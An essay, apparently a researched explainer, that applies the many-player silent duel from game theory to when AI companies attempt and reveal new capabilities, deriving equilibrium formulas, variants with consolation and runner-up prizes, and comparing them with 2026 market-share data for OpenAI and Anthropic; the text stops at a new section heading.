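# Does the silent duel predict when AI developers reveal a capability?

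## The silent duel and the question about AI developers

The silent duel is a problem in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Several marksmen walk towards separate targets. Each has one bullet and may fire at any point along the way. The guns are silent, so nobody knows whether a rival has already fired. Whoever hits their target from the greatest distance wins, but longer shots are more likely to miss.

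Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar choice. A company that shows a new capability before its rivals can gain customers, investment and prestige, but one that tries too soon may have nothing to show. The question is whether the two choices are similar enough for the duel's solution to predict when developers reveal what their systems can do.

### The rules

Alpern and Howard (2018), in *A Short Solution to the Many-Player Silent Duel with Arbitrary Consolation Prize*, give the rules for any number of equally skilled players. They measure the firing distance by x, the chance of missing. This chance is 1 at the far end of the range and falls to 0 as the marksman walks to the target, so a shot from x = 0.3 misses three times in ten. This measure removes the need to know how fast anyone's aim improves with each step.

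The prize is worth 1, and players who tie for it share it equally. If everybody misses, each player receives a consolation prize, c, which may be zero. In the standard game, a hit from a shorter distance than the winner's earns nothing, and a miss carries no penalty beyond the lost chance of winning. A player may also fire right at the target, from x = 0, where the shot cannot miss but wins only if every rival has already missed.

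The silent duel is a timing game, in which players decide when to act. *Continuous-time Games of Timing* (Laraki, Solan and Vieille, 2003) describes two other well-known types. In a war of attrition, the player who holds out longest wins. In a preemption game, each player prefers to act first, and may act early for fear that a rival will. A duelist also has some reason to fear that the rival will fire first, but firing first does not guarantee victory. Laraki and colleagues remark that competition between two firms over a new technology does not fit neatly into either type, because each firm wants to be first but also has a reason to wait, since the likely payoff improves with time.

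### What silence changes

In a noisy duel, everyone hears every shot. *Activity Sheet 1*, a classroom exercise on duels, includes a simple example in which two duelists, here called Ann and Ben, shoot at each other. Each duelist's chance of hitting rises by a sixth every second, so a shot after six seconds is certain to hit. Ben plans to fire after two seconds and Ann after three.

Ben hits one time in three. If he misses and Ann hears the shot, she can wait until the sixth second, when she is sure to hit him, so she wins two duels in three. With silent guns, an early miss is much less dangerous for Ben because Ann does not know he has fired. She fires after three seconds as planned, with an even chance of hitting, and wins only one duel in three. In another third of the duels, both miss.

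Yanovskaya's encyclopedia entry *Duel* expresses the difference as a formula. A win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and anything else as 0. In the silent game, a player who fires first with hitting chance p, against a rival who plans a later shot with hitting chance q, has an expected score of p − (1 − p)q. The noisy game's formula replaces q with the best hitting chance the rival can still get by waiting, which is normally 1. Ben's expected score is 0 in the silent game and −1/3 in the noisy one.

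### Why a predictable shot loses

Suppose two players compete with no consolation prize, and one always fires from x = 0.4. An opponent who knows this can fire from 0.41 and win 59 percent of the time, which is the chance that the shot hits. The predictable player hits 60 percent of the time but wins only if the opponent has missed, so that player wins about 25 percent of the time.

The obvious reply is to move out to 0.42, and the players can keep moving out past each other until they reach the halfway mark. Beyond that, walking up to the target works better. Against someone who always fires from 0.6, it wins 60 percent of the time, while a slightly longer shot wins less than 40 percent. But a player known for walking all the way up is the easiest of all to beat, since a shot from 0.01 wins 99 times in 100, and so the cycle starts again. Alpern and Howard's proof begins with a general version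 of this point: if all players give some fixed distance a positive probability, any one of them gains by moving that probability slightly further out.

The solution is to be unpredictable. In *Three Way Duels*, Ha (2019) explains the idea with rock-paper-scissors. Always playing rock is a pure strategy, and it loses every round to paper. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each move. Someone who plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each still loses an average of a quarter of the stake per round to an opponent who always plays paper. Only a player who chooses each move with probability one third gives the opponent nothing to exploit.

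A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. It is called mixed when the strategies are random. In the silent duel, the players choose their firing distances at random from a continuous range, and Alpern and Howard prove that there is exactly one equilibrium in which they all use the same probability distribution. The duel therefore predicts a probability for each part of that range, not a specific date.

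The silent duel's randomized timing may apply to companies even though executives presumably do not choose launch dates at random. Blackwell (2003), in *An Oral History with David Blackwell*, recalled a result about bluffing in card games that he had found with the mathematician Richard Bellman. A player can sort the possible cards into two groups beforehand and bluff only on cards from one of them. Opponents cannot see the card, so to them this looks the same as bluffing at random. Similarly, a developer's decision about when to reveal a capability might follow strictly from its private test results and still look random to a rival who cannot see them.

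### From RAND to two publishers

David Blackwell, an American statistician, spent several summers at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that worked mainly on warfare. In a 1985 interview reprinted in *Activity Sheet 1*, he recalled that the duel came up in conversation and that the noisy version took about a day to solve. He then thought of making the guns silent. He later explained in the oral history that the noisy duel has a definite moment to fire, while the solution to the silent duel is a probability distribution.

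Alpern and Howard date RAND's first extensive work on games of timing to 1948–1952, and name Lloyd Shapley, Bellman and several others alongside Blackwell. Some of this work stayed close to actual combat, such as *A Bomber-Fighter Duel* (Bellman and Blackwell, 1949), in which a fighter with one burst of rockets attacks a bomber that fires back intermittently. But when the interviewer asked Blackwell whether anyone had been in a position to use his results, he said people had understood them but he knew of no applications.

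Karlin (1959), in *Mathematical methods and theory in games, programming and economics*, published the solution to the classic two-player silent duel. He also gave a non-military example, which Alpern and Howard describe. Two publishers must each decide when to offer an author a contract, which is the equivalent of firing the shot. Each wants to make the first offer, but an author who has barely started the book will not be interested, and a refusal counts as a miss.

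### The duel in terms of AI

As of December 2026 the leading developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the same three that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described as leading in July. Meta and several Chinese companies also compete. A model of the race therefore needs at least three players, which is one reason to start from Alpern and Howard's version instead of the two-player original.

| In the duel | For an AI developer |
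|---|---|
| Shot | One committed attempt at a capability, such as a large training run or a try at an unsolved problem |
| Distance | How early the attempt comes, or how hard its goal is |
| Hit | The system can do what the developer was aiming for |
| Miss | The attempt fails |
| Prize | The gains from being first or best: customers, investment, scientific credit |
| Consolation prize | What each developer keeps if all of them fail, compared with losing to a winner |
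| Silence | Rivals do not learn that an attempt has failed |

The game sets the value of losing to a successful rival at zero, so the consolation prize c measures how much better off a developer is when everyone fails than when a rival succeeds. This can be a benefit that nobody awards, such as keeping customers who would have left for the winner.

Of the duel's assumptions, the single bullet probably fits AI developers worst, because a developer whose training run disappoints can start another. The assumption makes more sense for an attempt that uses up most of the available computing power, or for a contest that will end before anyone can try again.

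Distance in the silent duel can stand for earliness or difficulty, and the formulas are the same for both because they use only the chance of missing. If it stands for earliness, all the developers pursue the same capability, their chance of success grows as they work, and the earliest success wins. If it stands for difficulty, the hardest success wins. Most of Alpern and Howard's examples are of this second kind, such as athletes choosing how heavy a barbell to lift or mathematicians choosing which theorem to try to prove, with one attempt each. Under this reading, an AI company that tries a famous open problem instead of a modest one is firing from further away, regardless of when it tries.

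The two readings call for different evidence. To test whether developers reveal capabilities early, we need the dates of the reveals and a measure of how ready each system was. Testing whether they choose difficult targets requires an estimate, made before each attempt, of how likely it was to fail. Neither readiness nor the chance of failure is easy to measure from outside a company.

### Attempts, reveals and releases

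A marksman's shot has an immediate result, but an AI developer's attempt and reveal can be months apart. The attempt is the training run or the try at a problem, and it can take place without any outsider knowing. The reveal is the developer's first public statement or demonstration that it has the capability. A release gives people outside the company access to the capability, and may come with the reveal, later, or never. For example, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI spent a week in early September 2026 unveiling new capabilities and released its model GPT-6 Astra that same week.

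A reveal is public by nature, so only the attempt can be silent. Whether this rules out the silent duel depends on how distance is interpreted.

Prompt public announcements of success are compatible with the silent duel if failures stay private and only the first developer to succeed earns anything. A developer that hears of a rival's success has already lost. One that hears nothing cannot tell whether its rivals have failed or are still waiting, and its best plan is the same as it would be in complete silence.

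The argument breaks down when developers choose how difficult a problem to attempt, because a developer that learns of a rival's success before choosing can pick a slightly harder problem. For the silent duel to fit this reading, successes too must stay hidden until every developer has committed to a problem.

Developers, unlike the marksmen, can hit the target and keep quiet about it, so a reveal may come well after the success. The public record is also biased because it consists largely of hits. In Alpern and Howard's model, the density of successful shots at distance x is (1 − x) times the density of all shots at that distance. If developers made as many attempts from x = 0.8 as from x = 0.2, the record would contain four successes from x = 0.2 for every one from x = 0.8. Anyone who treated the reveals as the full set of attempts would conclude that developers were more cautious than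 they are.

### Models of AI release timing

No published study appears to fit a silent duel to AI developers, and the nearest work uses other games. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026) treats competing firms as players in a preemption game, where AI systems improve with development time but the first firm to market gains an advantage. In equilibrium, the firms release earlier than would be best for society. Releasing early in this game means releasing a poorer and less safe product, whereas an early shot in the silent duel may miss entirely.

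*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) also calls the race a preemption game, but it lets firms release repeatedly, which fits the industry better than giving each firm a single bullet. In one version of the calculation, where a release costs 0.6 percent of annual revenue, each firm releases four times a year, while a planner acting for society would choose six. Firms therefore release too seldom in this model but too soon in the other, largely because this model includes the benefit to users that developers cannot charge for, while the other includes the harm that premature releases do to the public.

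*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a game between an AI laboratory, a defender of computer systems and an attacker. The laboratory usually does best by giving the defender access first, but the game does not include a rival developer.

Two models from outside AI are closer in form to the duel. *A Versatile Stochastic Duel Game* (2019) proposes a duel between Apple and Samsung as a guide to product launches, and assumes that both know the chances of success. In *Publish and perish*, each firm fixes its release date in advance and tries to have the latest product on the market for as long as possible. AI models displace one another at the top of rankings in a similar way, but every release in the game succeeds, so the game leaves out the risk of missing that makes a duelist wait.

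## How the equilibrium is worked out and what it predicts

Alpern and Howard begin their proof by supposing that the game has a symmetric equilibrium, in which all players use the same random strategy, and then work out what that strategy must be. There are n players, each with expected payoff v, and b is the greatest distance from which anyone fires. Each player's overall chance of missing, averaged over all the distances the player might choose, is p. The consolation prize c is at least 0 and less than 1.

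To describe a rival's result, the proof also uses F(x), the chance that a given player does not hit from further away than x, meaning that the player either misses or hits from x or closer. At the target, F equals p, since only a miss counts. F rises with distance and reaches 1 at b, because nobody fires from beyond b.

### No favourite distance and no gaps

Suppose two players each fire from exactly x = 0.4 one time in ten and spread their remaining shots over other distances. When one of them fires from 0.4, the chance that both hit from there and share the prize is 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.6, or 3.6 percent. By stepping back to 0.401, that player would win those ties outright, gaining 1.8 percent of the prize and losing at most 0.1 percent through poorer aim. A small enough step back likewise gains more than it loses at any distance that both players choose with positive probability, however small.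 The exception is x = 1, where there is no room to step back, but nobody would fire from there because every shot misses.

The range of distances cannot have a gap in it either. If nobody ever fired from between 0.3 and 0.4, a player about to fire from 0.4 could walk on to 0.3 without any rival firing in the meantime. The player would still fire before the same rivals and would be more likely to hit. For the same reason, the range must extend to the target.

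*A Reverse War of Attrition* (2026) applies similar arguments to another game, in which players commit to dates in advance, gain by waiting, and are penalized if the rival moves first. In that game too, no single date after the start can have a positive probability in a symmetric equilibrium, and the possible dates form an unbroken interval. A spread of dates is therefore weak evidence for the silent duel in particular, and the shape of the spread is more informative.

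### Making every distance pay the same

A player who chooses at random among several distances must expect the same payoff from each. If one distance had a lower expected payoff, the player would stop using it. This condition determines F.

A shot from x hits with probability 1 − x. It then wins if none of the n − 1 rivals has hit from further away, which has probability F(x)^(n−1) because the players choose independently. The shot misses with probability x, and the player then receives c only if every rival has missed too, which has probability p^(n−1). So for every distance between 0 and b,

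(1 − x) F(x)^(n−1) + c x p^(n−1) = v.

At the target, x is 0 and F is p, so the equation becomes v = p^(n−1). A player who walks all the way to the target cannot miss and wins exactly when all rivals have missed. Since every other distance gives the same expected payoff, p^(n−1) is also the value of the game to each player.

Putting this value of v back into the equation and solving for F gives

F(x) = p [(1 − cx)/(1 − x)]^(1/(n−1)).

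F equals 1 at the greatest distance, b, which gives b = (1 − v)/(1 − cv). Nobody gains by firing from further away, because a shot from b already beats any other successful shot and the extra distance only makes a miss more likely.

The miss probability p is still unknown, and Alpern and Howard find it by adding up the prizes. If anyone hits, the players receive 1 between them. If all miss, which has probability pⁿ, they receive nc. The expected total must equal n times each player's expected payoff:

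(1 − pⁿ) + nc pⁿ = n p^(n−1).

Dividing by pⁿ and rearranging gives

(1/p)ⁿ = 1 − nc + n/p.

This equation has exactly one solution with p between 0 and 1. If z = 1/p, the left side is the curve zⁿ and the right side is a straight line with slope n. At z = 1, the curve lies below the line and has the same slope. Beyond that point the curve keeps getting steeper, so it crosses the line once.

The last step is to turn F into a distribution of shots. The slope of F is the density of hits at x, the probability of a hit per unit of distance. Only a fraction 1 − x of shots from that distance hit, so dividing the slope by 1 − x gives g(x), the density of all shots.

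### The classic duel

In the original two-player game, the players split the prize if both miss, so n = 2 and c = 1/2. The equation for p becomes (1/p)² = 2/p, so each player misses half the time. The expected payoff is also 1/2, as it must be when two equal players compete for a fixed total of 1. The greatest distance is (1 − 1/2)/(1 − 1/4) = 2/3, so nobody fires before the chance of hitting reaches one third. The density of shots is

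g(x) = 1/(4(1 − x)³).

This density is 27 times as high at the greatest distance as at the target. Five shots in eight have a less than even chance of hitting, and the median shot has a chance of about 45 percent. The average is higher, at exactly 50 percent, because a minority of players walk much closer before firing. About one in ten waits until the chance of hitting has passed 75 percent.

*Winner-Takes-All Games* (Alpern and Howard, 2017) reaches the same solution by another route, which shows how a player should respond to a rival who is too cautious or too bold. It treats each player as first choosing an overall chance of missing and then spreading the shots as well as possible. If the rival's overall chance of missing, q, is below 1/2, the best reply is to miss with probability √(q/2), which is always bolder than the rival. For example, the best reply to a rival who misses 20 percent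 of the time is to miss about 32 percent of the time, and the best reply to that is about 40 percent. If the rival misses more than half the time, the best reply is to walk right up to the target before firing. The only equilibrium, where neither player has a reason to change, is for both to miss exactly half the time.

### Adding rivals

In an ordinary prize competition nobody is paid for failing, so c = 0. The equation for p is then (1/p)ⁿ = 1 + n/p. For three players, p = 0.532, and squaring this gives an expected payoff of 0.283. The table gives results for different numbers of players.

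| Players | Hit chance of the earliest possible shot | Hit chance of the median shot | Each player's chance of missing | Chance that all miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.10 |

Each player's expected payoff equals the hit chance of the earliest shot. That shot, taken from the greatest distance, wins whenever it hits, and every other distance must give the same expected payoff.

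With six players, the median shot has only a one in four chance of hitting, because if a player waits for better odds, one of the five rivals will probably hit first from further away. The extra attempts more than make up for the poorer aim, so the chance that everybody misses falls from 17 percent with two players to 10 percent with six. Competition still makes a hit less certain, since players who all walked up to their targets would never miss.

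Duplicate successes are also common. With three players, at least two hit their targets in about 45 percent of contests, although only one wins. If a runner-up has no reason to announce its success, the public may never learn about it.

### From hit chances to dates

The theorem measures distance by the chance of missing, so converting its results to dates requires an accuracy curve, which relates time to the chance of hitting. Sakaguchi (2006), in *Equilibrium in N-Player Competitive Silent Games of Timing*, solves the case without a consolation prize for any steadily rising curve. The curve affects the date of the earliest shot but not the players' expected payoff.

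With three players, the earliest shot comes when the hit chance is 0.28. If the chance rises evenly during the walk, the players reach this point 28 percent of the way through. If it rises with the square of time, so that most of the improvement comes late, they reach it 53 percent of the way through. If it rises with the square root of time, they reach it only 8 percent of the way through. A long wait before the first attempt could therefore mean that the developers are cautious or that progress was slow at first.

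The curve also affects how the attempts cluster in time. Attempts are always densest per unit of hit chance at the start of the range, and they are usually densest per day there too, including when the hit chance grows exponentially. But if a technical advance suddenly raises everyone's hit chance from 0.35 to 0.6, all the attempts due between those two values happen within a few days of the advance.

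### What the theory predicts

If AI developers behaved like equally skilled duelists with no consolation prize, their attempts would have five features:

1. No developer makes an attempt until its chance of success has reached a threshold, which is 28 percent with three developers.
2. Attempts are densest just after the threshold. With three developers, half of them come while the chance of success is between 28 and 41 percent.
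3. With more rivals, developers make earlier or more ambitious attempts, and a larger share of the attempts fail.
4. Each developer's choice is independent of the others', so how far one has gone before its attempt says nothing about how far its rivals will go.
5. Within the range of distances that developers use, early and late attempts are equally likely to win.

The first prediction is the least useful test, because almost any sensible developer would avoid a nearly hopeless attempt. The threshold would support the duel only if it were near the predicted value and fell as rivals entered. The third prediction is a stricter test, but players in a preemption game can also act earlier when they have more rivals.

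The silent duel differs from games in which players react to one another because its players choose independently. A developer that hears of a rival's failure has less reason to hurry, so news of failures would link the developers' choices. The dates of attempts alone cannot show whether developers chose independently, because a new generation of chips improves everyone's chances at once and would bring attempts close together even if each developer had set its threshold alone. The test has to compare the developers' chances of success at the time of each attempt, which outsiders can only estimate.

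The fifth prediction follows from the equal payoffs. With no consolation prize, a player's expected payoff is the chance of winning, so shots from every distance in use must win equally often. Long shots hit less often but win more often when they hit. Testing this prediction would require data on failures, because the test compares wins with attempts.

All these figures change if failure or second place brings a reward. In the two-player game, for example, sharing the prize when both players miss lowers the threshold from 0.41 to 0.33.

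### Successes, winners and missing failures

Public records consist mostly of successes, so they should follow the density of hits, (1 − x)g(x), rather than the density of shots, g(x). This matters for the second prediction. With three players and no consolation prize, shots are about 23 times as dense at the threshold as at the target, while hits are less than seven times as dense. The median hit comes from a distance where the chance of hitting is 0.48, compared with 0.41 for the median shot.

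Someone who can estimate the chance of success before each attempt can correct for this by weighting each success by one divided by that chance. A success that had a 30 percent chance then counts as about 3.3 attempts, and one that had a 90 percent chance counts as about 1.1. The weighted successes recover the distribution of all attempts. But for the attempts least likely to succeed, a small error in the estimated chance changes the weight a lot.

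When c = 0, every distance wins equally often, so the winning shots have the same distribution as all the shots. Longer shots miss more often, but shorter shots more often hit and still lose to a rival, and the two effects cancel. The successful shots have a different distribution because they include those that hit but lost. If the duel does describe AI developers, a list of the first developer to show each capability would therefore need no correction, but a list of every developer that showed it would.

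This balance is exact only without a consolation prize. With one, long shots can win less often than close ones, because they are also more likely to bring the player a share of c. In the classic duel, a shot from zero distance wins half the time and one from the greatest distance wins a third of the time. Winning shots therefore tend to be taken closer to the target than shots overall, but not as close as successful shots. The median chance of hitting is 0.45 for all shots, 0.46 for winning shots and 0.50 for successful ones.

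### Players of unequal skill

AI developers differ in computing power, staff and data, so they are unlikely to have the same chance of success on the same day. *On a Three-Person Silent Marksmanship Contest* (Kurisu, 1980) works out several examples with three players of unequal skill and no consolation prize.

In one example, two players' chances of hitting rise evenly with time, while the third player's chance is lower throughout. Halfway through the walk, the stronger players have a 50 percent chance and the weaker player has a 35 percent chance. All three may start firing at the same point, 36 percent of the way through the walk, even though the stronger players then have a 36 percent chance of hitting and the weaker one has only 21 percent. When all three are equally accurate, they may start after 28 percent of the walk.

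The weaker player also waits until the end to fire 44 percent of the time, and then wins if both stronger players have missed. In Kurisu's example with one stronger and two weaker players, the stronger player has always fired by the time 83 percent of the walk is over, while the weaker two may fire at any time up to the end.

A wider difference in skill can keep the weakest player from firing early. In another of Kurisu's examples, the players' chances of hitting halfway through the walk are 71, 50 and 25 percent. The two stronger players may fire after 30 percent of the walk, but the weakest never fires before 93 percent and waits until the end 92 percent of the time. The weakest player still wins about 16 percent of the contests, compared with 55 percent for the strongest.

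An AI developer that is behind may therefore make its attempt late because it has little chance of winning early, even if it is no more cautious than the leaders. More skilled developers will also tend to make their attempts earlier. A researcher who pooled data on strong and weak developers could mistake this pattern for developers reacting to one another, although each chooses independently.

*The existence and uniqueness of Nash equilibrium point in an m-player game* (Presman and Sonin, 2006) extends the analysis to any number of players with different accuracy curves. Under what Presman and Sonin call natural assumptions about the curves, they prove that the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium and show how to construct it. Uniqueness matters for prediction because an observer would not know which equilibrium to expect if there were several.

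Alpern and Howard credit Henig and O'Neill's *Games of Boldness, Where the Player Performing the Hardest Task Wins* (1992) with proving that the equilibrium is unique for equally skilled players. That proof covers the difficulty version of the duel without a consolation prize. Alpern and Howard's own theorem allows a consolation prize but shows only that there is one symmetric equilibrium. It does not rule out others in which equal players behave differently. Presman and Sonin do not include a consolation prize, so neither their theorem nor Alpern and Howard's covers unequal developers who also gain something when everyone fails.

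### One shot, a fixed end and a known curve

The theorem assumes that each player has only one shot. A developer that can try again loses less by missing, so the one-shot solution may not describe the first of several attempts. *Stochastic Marksmanship Contest Games with Random Termination* (Saito and Dohi, 2015) traces work on silent duels with several bullets back to Restrepo, but that work concerns two players, and the AI race has more.

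The standard duel also lets the players walk all the way to the target. A real contest might end sooner, for instance if funding runs out or the capability loses its value. Saito and Dohi describe two-player duels that can end at a random time. A player then multiplies the chance of hitting by the chance that the contest is still open, and never waits past the point where this product is highest.

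Suppose two equal players' chances of hitting rise evenly and the contest is equally likely to end at any moment of the walk. Neither player waits beyond the halfway point, and the earliest shot comes when the chance of hitting is about 0.23, instead of 0.41. Developers who expect their opportunity to close could therefore make much riskier attempts than the standard duel predicts, even with no additional rivals and no reward for failure.

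Finally, every player must know the accuracy curve. A marksman can learn it by practising, but a developer attempting something new has to estimate its own and its rivals' chances of success. If a developer believes its chance is 40 percent when it is really 20 percent, it may make its attempt at what seems a sensible time and succeed only half as often as it expected. Its failures would then look like those of a developer that knowingly accepted a low chance of success because it faced more rivals. To tell these cases apart, a study would need the developer's forecast from before the attempt as well as the result.

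## Rewards for failure and for second place

The 28 percent threshold for three developers is based on the assumptions that only the winner gains anything and that losing carries no extra penalty. In practice, a developer may keep its customers if every rival fails too. It may also earn money from a capability it reaches second, or damage its reputation with a failed launch. These possibilities change how long a duelist should wait, but not all in the same direction.

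### The consolation prize

For two players, Alpern and Howard's equation for the chance of missing has a simple solution:

p = 1/(1 + √(2 − 2c)).

In the classic duel, where the consolation prize c is 0.5, the players fire sooner and miss more often than they do when c is 0. When c is 0.8, they fire even sooner, and each player misses 61 percent of the time. The earliest shot then has a hit chance of 0.24, compared with 0.41 when c is 0.

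Without a consolation prize, every distance used in equilibrium has an expected payoff of 0.41. Suppose c rises to 0.8 and the rival does not react. The rival still misses 41 percent of the time, so a miss is now worth 0.8 × 0.41, or about 0.33. A shot from right at the target never misses, so its payoff stays at 0.41. A shot from the greatest distance misses 59 percent of the time, so its payoff rises to about 0.61. Long shots are now better, so both players move outwards until the extra competition there removes the advantage.

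When c is greater than 1/n, the n consolation prizes add up to more than the single prize, so the players as a group would do best if nobody hit. With two players and c = 0.8, each would receive 0.8 if both missed on purpose, but in equilibrium each expects only 0.61. An agreement to miss would not hold without enforcement, because a player who expects the rival to miss can walk up to the target, hit it and collect 1.

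For an AI developer, c depends on two amounts of money, both measured against what happens if everyone fails. Call the developer's gain from winning G, and its loss if a rival wins L. The game sets losing to a rival at 0 and winning at 1, so

c = L/(L + G).

If a new capability brings in only first-time buyers, the losers lose nothing and c is 0. If all the winner's new customers come from the losers, c is 1/n, as in the classic duel. For c to exceed 1/n, the losers together must lose more than the winner gains, which could happen if the new capability sets off a price war.

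### A prize for second place

Alpern and Howard's theorem includes neither a runner-up prize nor a failure cost, but the same method works for both. The calculations below extend their proof and cover two players with no consolation prize.

With a runner-up prize r, a hit earns 1 if the rival has not hit from further away and r if the rival has. Every distance in use must again have the same expected payoff, v:

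(1 − x)[F(x) + r(1 − F(x))] = v.

At the target, x is 0 and F is p, so v = r + (1 − r)p. A successful shot from the greatest distance always wins, so the hit chance of that shot is also v. The players receive 1 between them if anyone hits, plus r if both do. Their expected total must equal 2v:

(1 − p²) + r(1 − p)² = 2v.

Substituting for v and simplifying gives

(1 − r)p² + 2p − (1 − r) = 0.

With r = 0.5, each player misses only 24 percent of the time, and nobody fires before the hit chance reaches 0.62.

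A runner-up prize helps only players who wait. In the standard equilibrium, a player who walks up to the target finds 59 percent of the time that the rival has already hit it. Raising the value of that outcome from 0 to 0.5 adds about 0.29 to the player's expected payoff. The earliest shot gains nothing, because a hit from the greatest distance never comes second. If second place is worth as much as first (r = 1), both players walk all the way up to the target.

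The effect is even larger with three players. If every success after the first earns 0.5, the hit chance at the earliest shot rises from 0.28 to 0.53. A large reward for later successes can therefore outweigh the pressure from additional rivals.

These figures assume the winner keeps the whole prize even if somebody else succeeds later. In a market, the runner-up usually takes some of the winner's customers. If the runner-up's quarter of the prize comes out of the winner's share, the earliest shot in the two-player game has a 0.56 chance of hitting, compared with 0.50 if the quarter is added to the prize. If the winner and runner-up end up with half each, nobody fires before reaching the target.

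### A cost of failure

If a miss costs k, whatever the rival does, the condition for equal payoffs becomes

(1 − x)F(x) − kx = v.

A player who walks up to the target never pays the cost, so v = p. Adding up the prizes and subtracting the expected costs gives (1 − p²) − 2kp = 2p, or

p² + 2(1 + k)p − 1 = 0.

Early shots are the most likely to incur the penalty, so players wait. The earliest shot has a hit chance of (k + p)/(1 + k). With k = 0.5, that chance is 0.54, and each player misses 30 percent of the time.

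| Two-player game | Each player's chance of missing | Hit chance of the earliest shot | Hit chance of the median shot | Chance that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard game | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| Consolation prize of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Consolation prize of 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Runner-up prize of 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| Failure cost of 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.09 |

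A reward for second place and a penalty for failure both delay shots, while a consolation prize brings them forward. Alpern and Howard note that the designer of a research tournament could vary the consolation prize, c. By these figures, a designer who wants daring attempts should raise c, and one who mainly wants somebody to succeed should reward second place.

A failure cost can cancel a consolation prize more than twice as large. A player who misses collects the consolation prize only if the rival misses too, so in the standard equilibrium a prize of 0.5 is worth only about 0.21 to a player who has missed. A failure cost of that amount cancels it and restores the standard solution.

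Failure can also have a benefit. A developer may learn something useful from a failed training run, and it keeps that knowledge even if a rival succeeds. This makes early attempts more attractive.

### An incumbent against a newcomer

A company with many customers may lose a lot if a rival wins, while a newcomer has few customers to lose. Suppose the two are equally skilled, but the incumbent's consolation prize is 0.8 and the newcomer's is 0. The same method gives an equilibrium in which the incumbent behaves exactly as in the standard duel, never firing before its hit chance reaches 0.41. But 25 percent of the time, the newcomer now waits until it reaches the target before firing.

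The incumbent's consolation prize affects only the newcomer's strategy because, in a mixed equilibrium, each player's randomness has to keep the other player indifferent between distances. The newcomer's payoffs have not changed, so the incumbent's old strategy still keeps the newcomer indifferent. The prize makes long shots more attractive to the incumbent, and the newcomer offsets this by waiting more often, which gives the incumbent's closer shots a better chance of winning. A study that looked for the effect of a developer's safety net only in that developer's own timing would therefore miss it.

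### What the leading model earns

Spending data give some idea of the prize. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Just over two weeks later, *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gave spending figures from two companies. On Ramp, a corporate expense platform, Astra accounted for about 13 percent of business spending on AI and Anthropic's Claude Fable for about 8 percent. On OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to many companies' models, users had spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's in the previous week. OpenAI had not led on that measure for more than two and a half years.

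Fable was on the market before Astra, so if the prize goes to whoever is earliest, Astra is the runner-up. Astra earned more than Fable, so r would be above 1 and there would be no reason to hurry. Fable can be the runner-up only if the more advanced model wins regardless of date, as in the version of the duel in which distance represents difficulty. In that case r is 8 divided by 13, or 0.62, and in the two-player game nobody would make an attempt before its chance of success reached 69 percent.

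Astra's 13 percent does not measure what OpenAI gained from the launch either. Kitson's *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (2026) described a shift towards OpenAI in Ramp's data ten days before Astra came out. Some Astra customers had presumably been paying for older OpenAI models. Astra also cost about two and a half times as much as its predecessor, according to The AI Downside's anonymous blog post *OpenAI Launched GPT-6 Astra to Headlines, Not to Paying Users* (2026), so a customer could spend far more on OpenAI without using its models more.

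Company revenue gives another rough comparison. The Straits Times put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion at the end of July and OpenAI's at more than $40 billion. OpenAI, in second place, was earning about three fifths as much as Anthropic. But these totals combine many products and several years of sales, while r concerns a single contest.

By October, Astra's effect on Anthropic looked modest. Kharazian (2026) reported in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that spending on tokens, the units of text by which developers charge, rose 2.1 percent for OpenAI and 0.5 percent for Anthropic that month. The share of Ramp's business customers that paid Anthropic rose by 1.1 percentage points to 44.8 percent, while OpenAI's share stayed at 40.6 percent. Anthropic might have grown faster without Astra, but the whole market was growing slowly, with total AI spending up only 1.65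 percent in October.

### Buying from both

Kharazian also found that 56.8 percent of the businesses paid for AI from any provider. Since the shares for Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4 percent, at least 28.6 percent must have paid both. So at least seven in ten of OpenAI's business customers on Ramp also paid Anthropic. These companies already buy from both, so a developer that comes second does not need to persuade them to leave the winner.

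Individual applications concentrate their use more than companies do. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which uses OpenRouter records, found that only 35.8 percent of applications used two or more models in the latest month. OpenRouter's users differ from Ramp's, but the two findings are compatible if a company buys from several developers and uses one model for each job. In that case, the runner-up prize may be close to zero for a particular job but much larger across a company's whole budget.

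Counting customers can also mislead, because a few provide most of the money. Kharazian estimated that 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic receive. If those businesses moved most of their spending to the better model but kept a small account with the other, the runner-up would keep its customers but lose most of the prize.

### How long a lead lasts

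Investors who spoke to Reuters expected the lead among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers to change repeatedly as new models came out. Some also doubted that Astra seriously threatened Anthropic, partly because large companies take a long time to replace a supplier. If the second company to succeed is the established supplier, it may therefore keep customers while it catches up, and it may soon take the lead.

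Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* described a similar pattern in April 2026. OpenAI had led until the previous autumn, when Google took the lead. By spring, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue from businesses. Executives told Axios that their technology teams were avoiding long commitments to one model so they could switch, and several Wall Street banks wanted to offer their staff a choice of models.

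Suppose a capability earns the same revenue every month for a year before something better replaces it. The first developer to succeed has the market to itself for six months, and then a second developer takes half of it. The winner collects nine months' revenue and the runner-up collects three. In the two-player game, neither developer would make an attempt until its chance of success reached 56 percent. If the winner's lead lasted only three months, the threshold would be 70 percent. So frequent changes of leader, which look like a sign of a frantic race, could make developers more patient.

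A short lead also makes failure more expensive relative to the prize. In the model, k is a fraction of the prize, so a launch failure that costs $1 billion counts for twice as much if the prize falls from $10 billion to $5 billion.

### Whether customers stay with the first model that works

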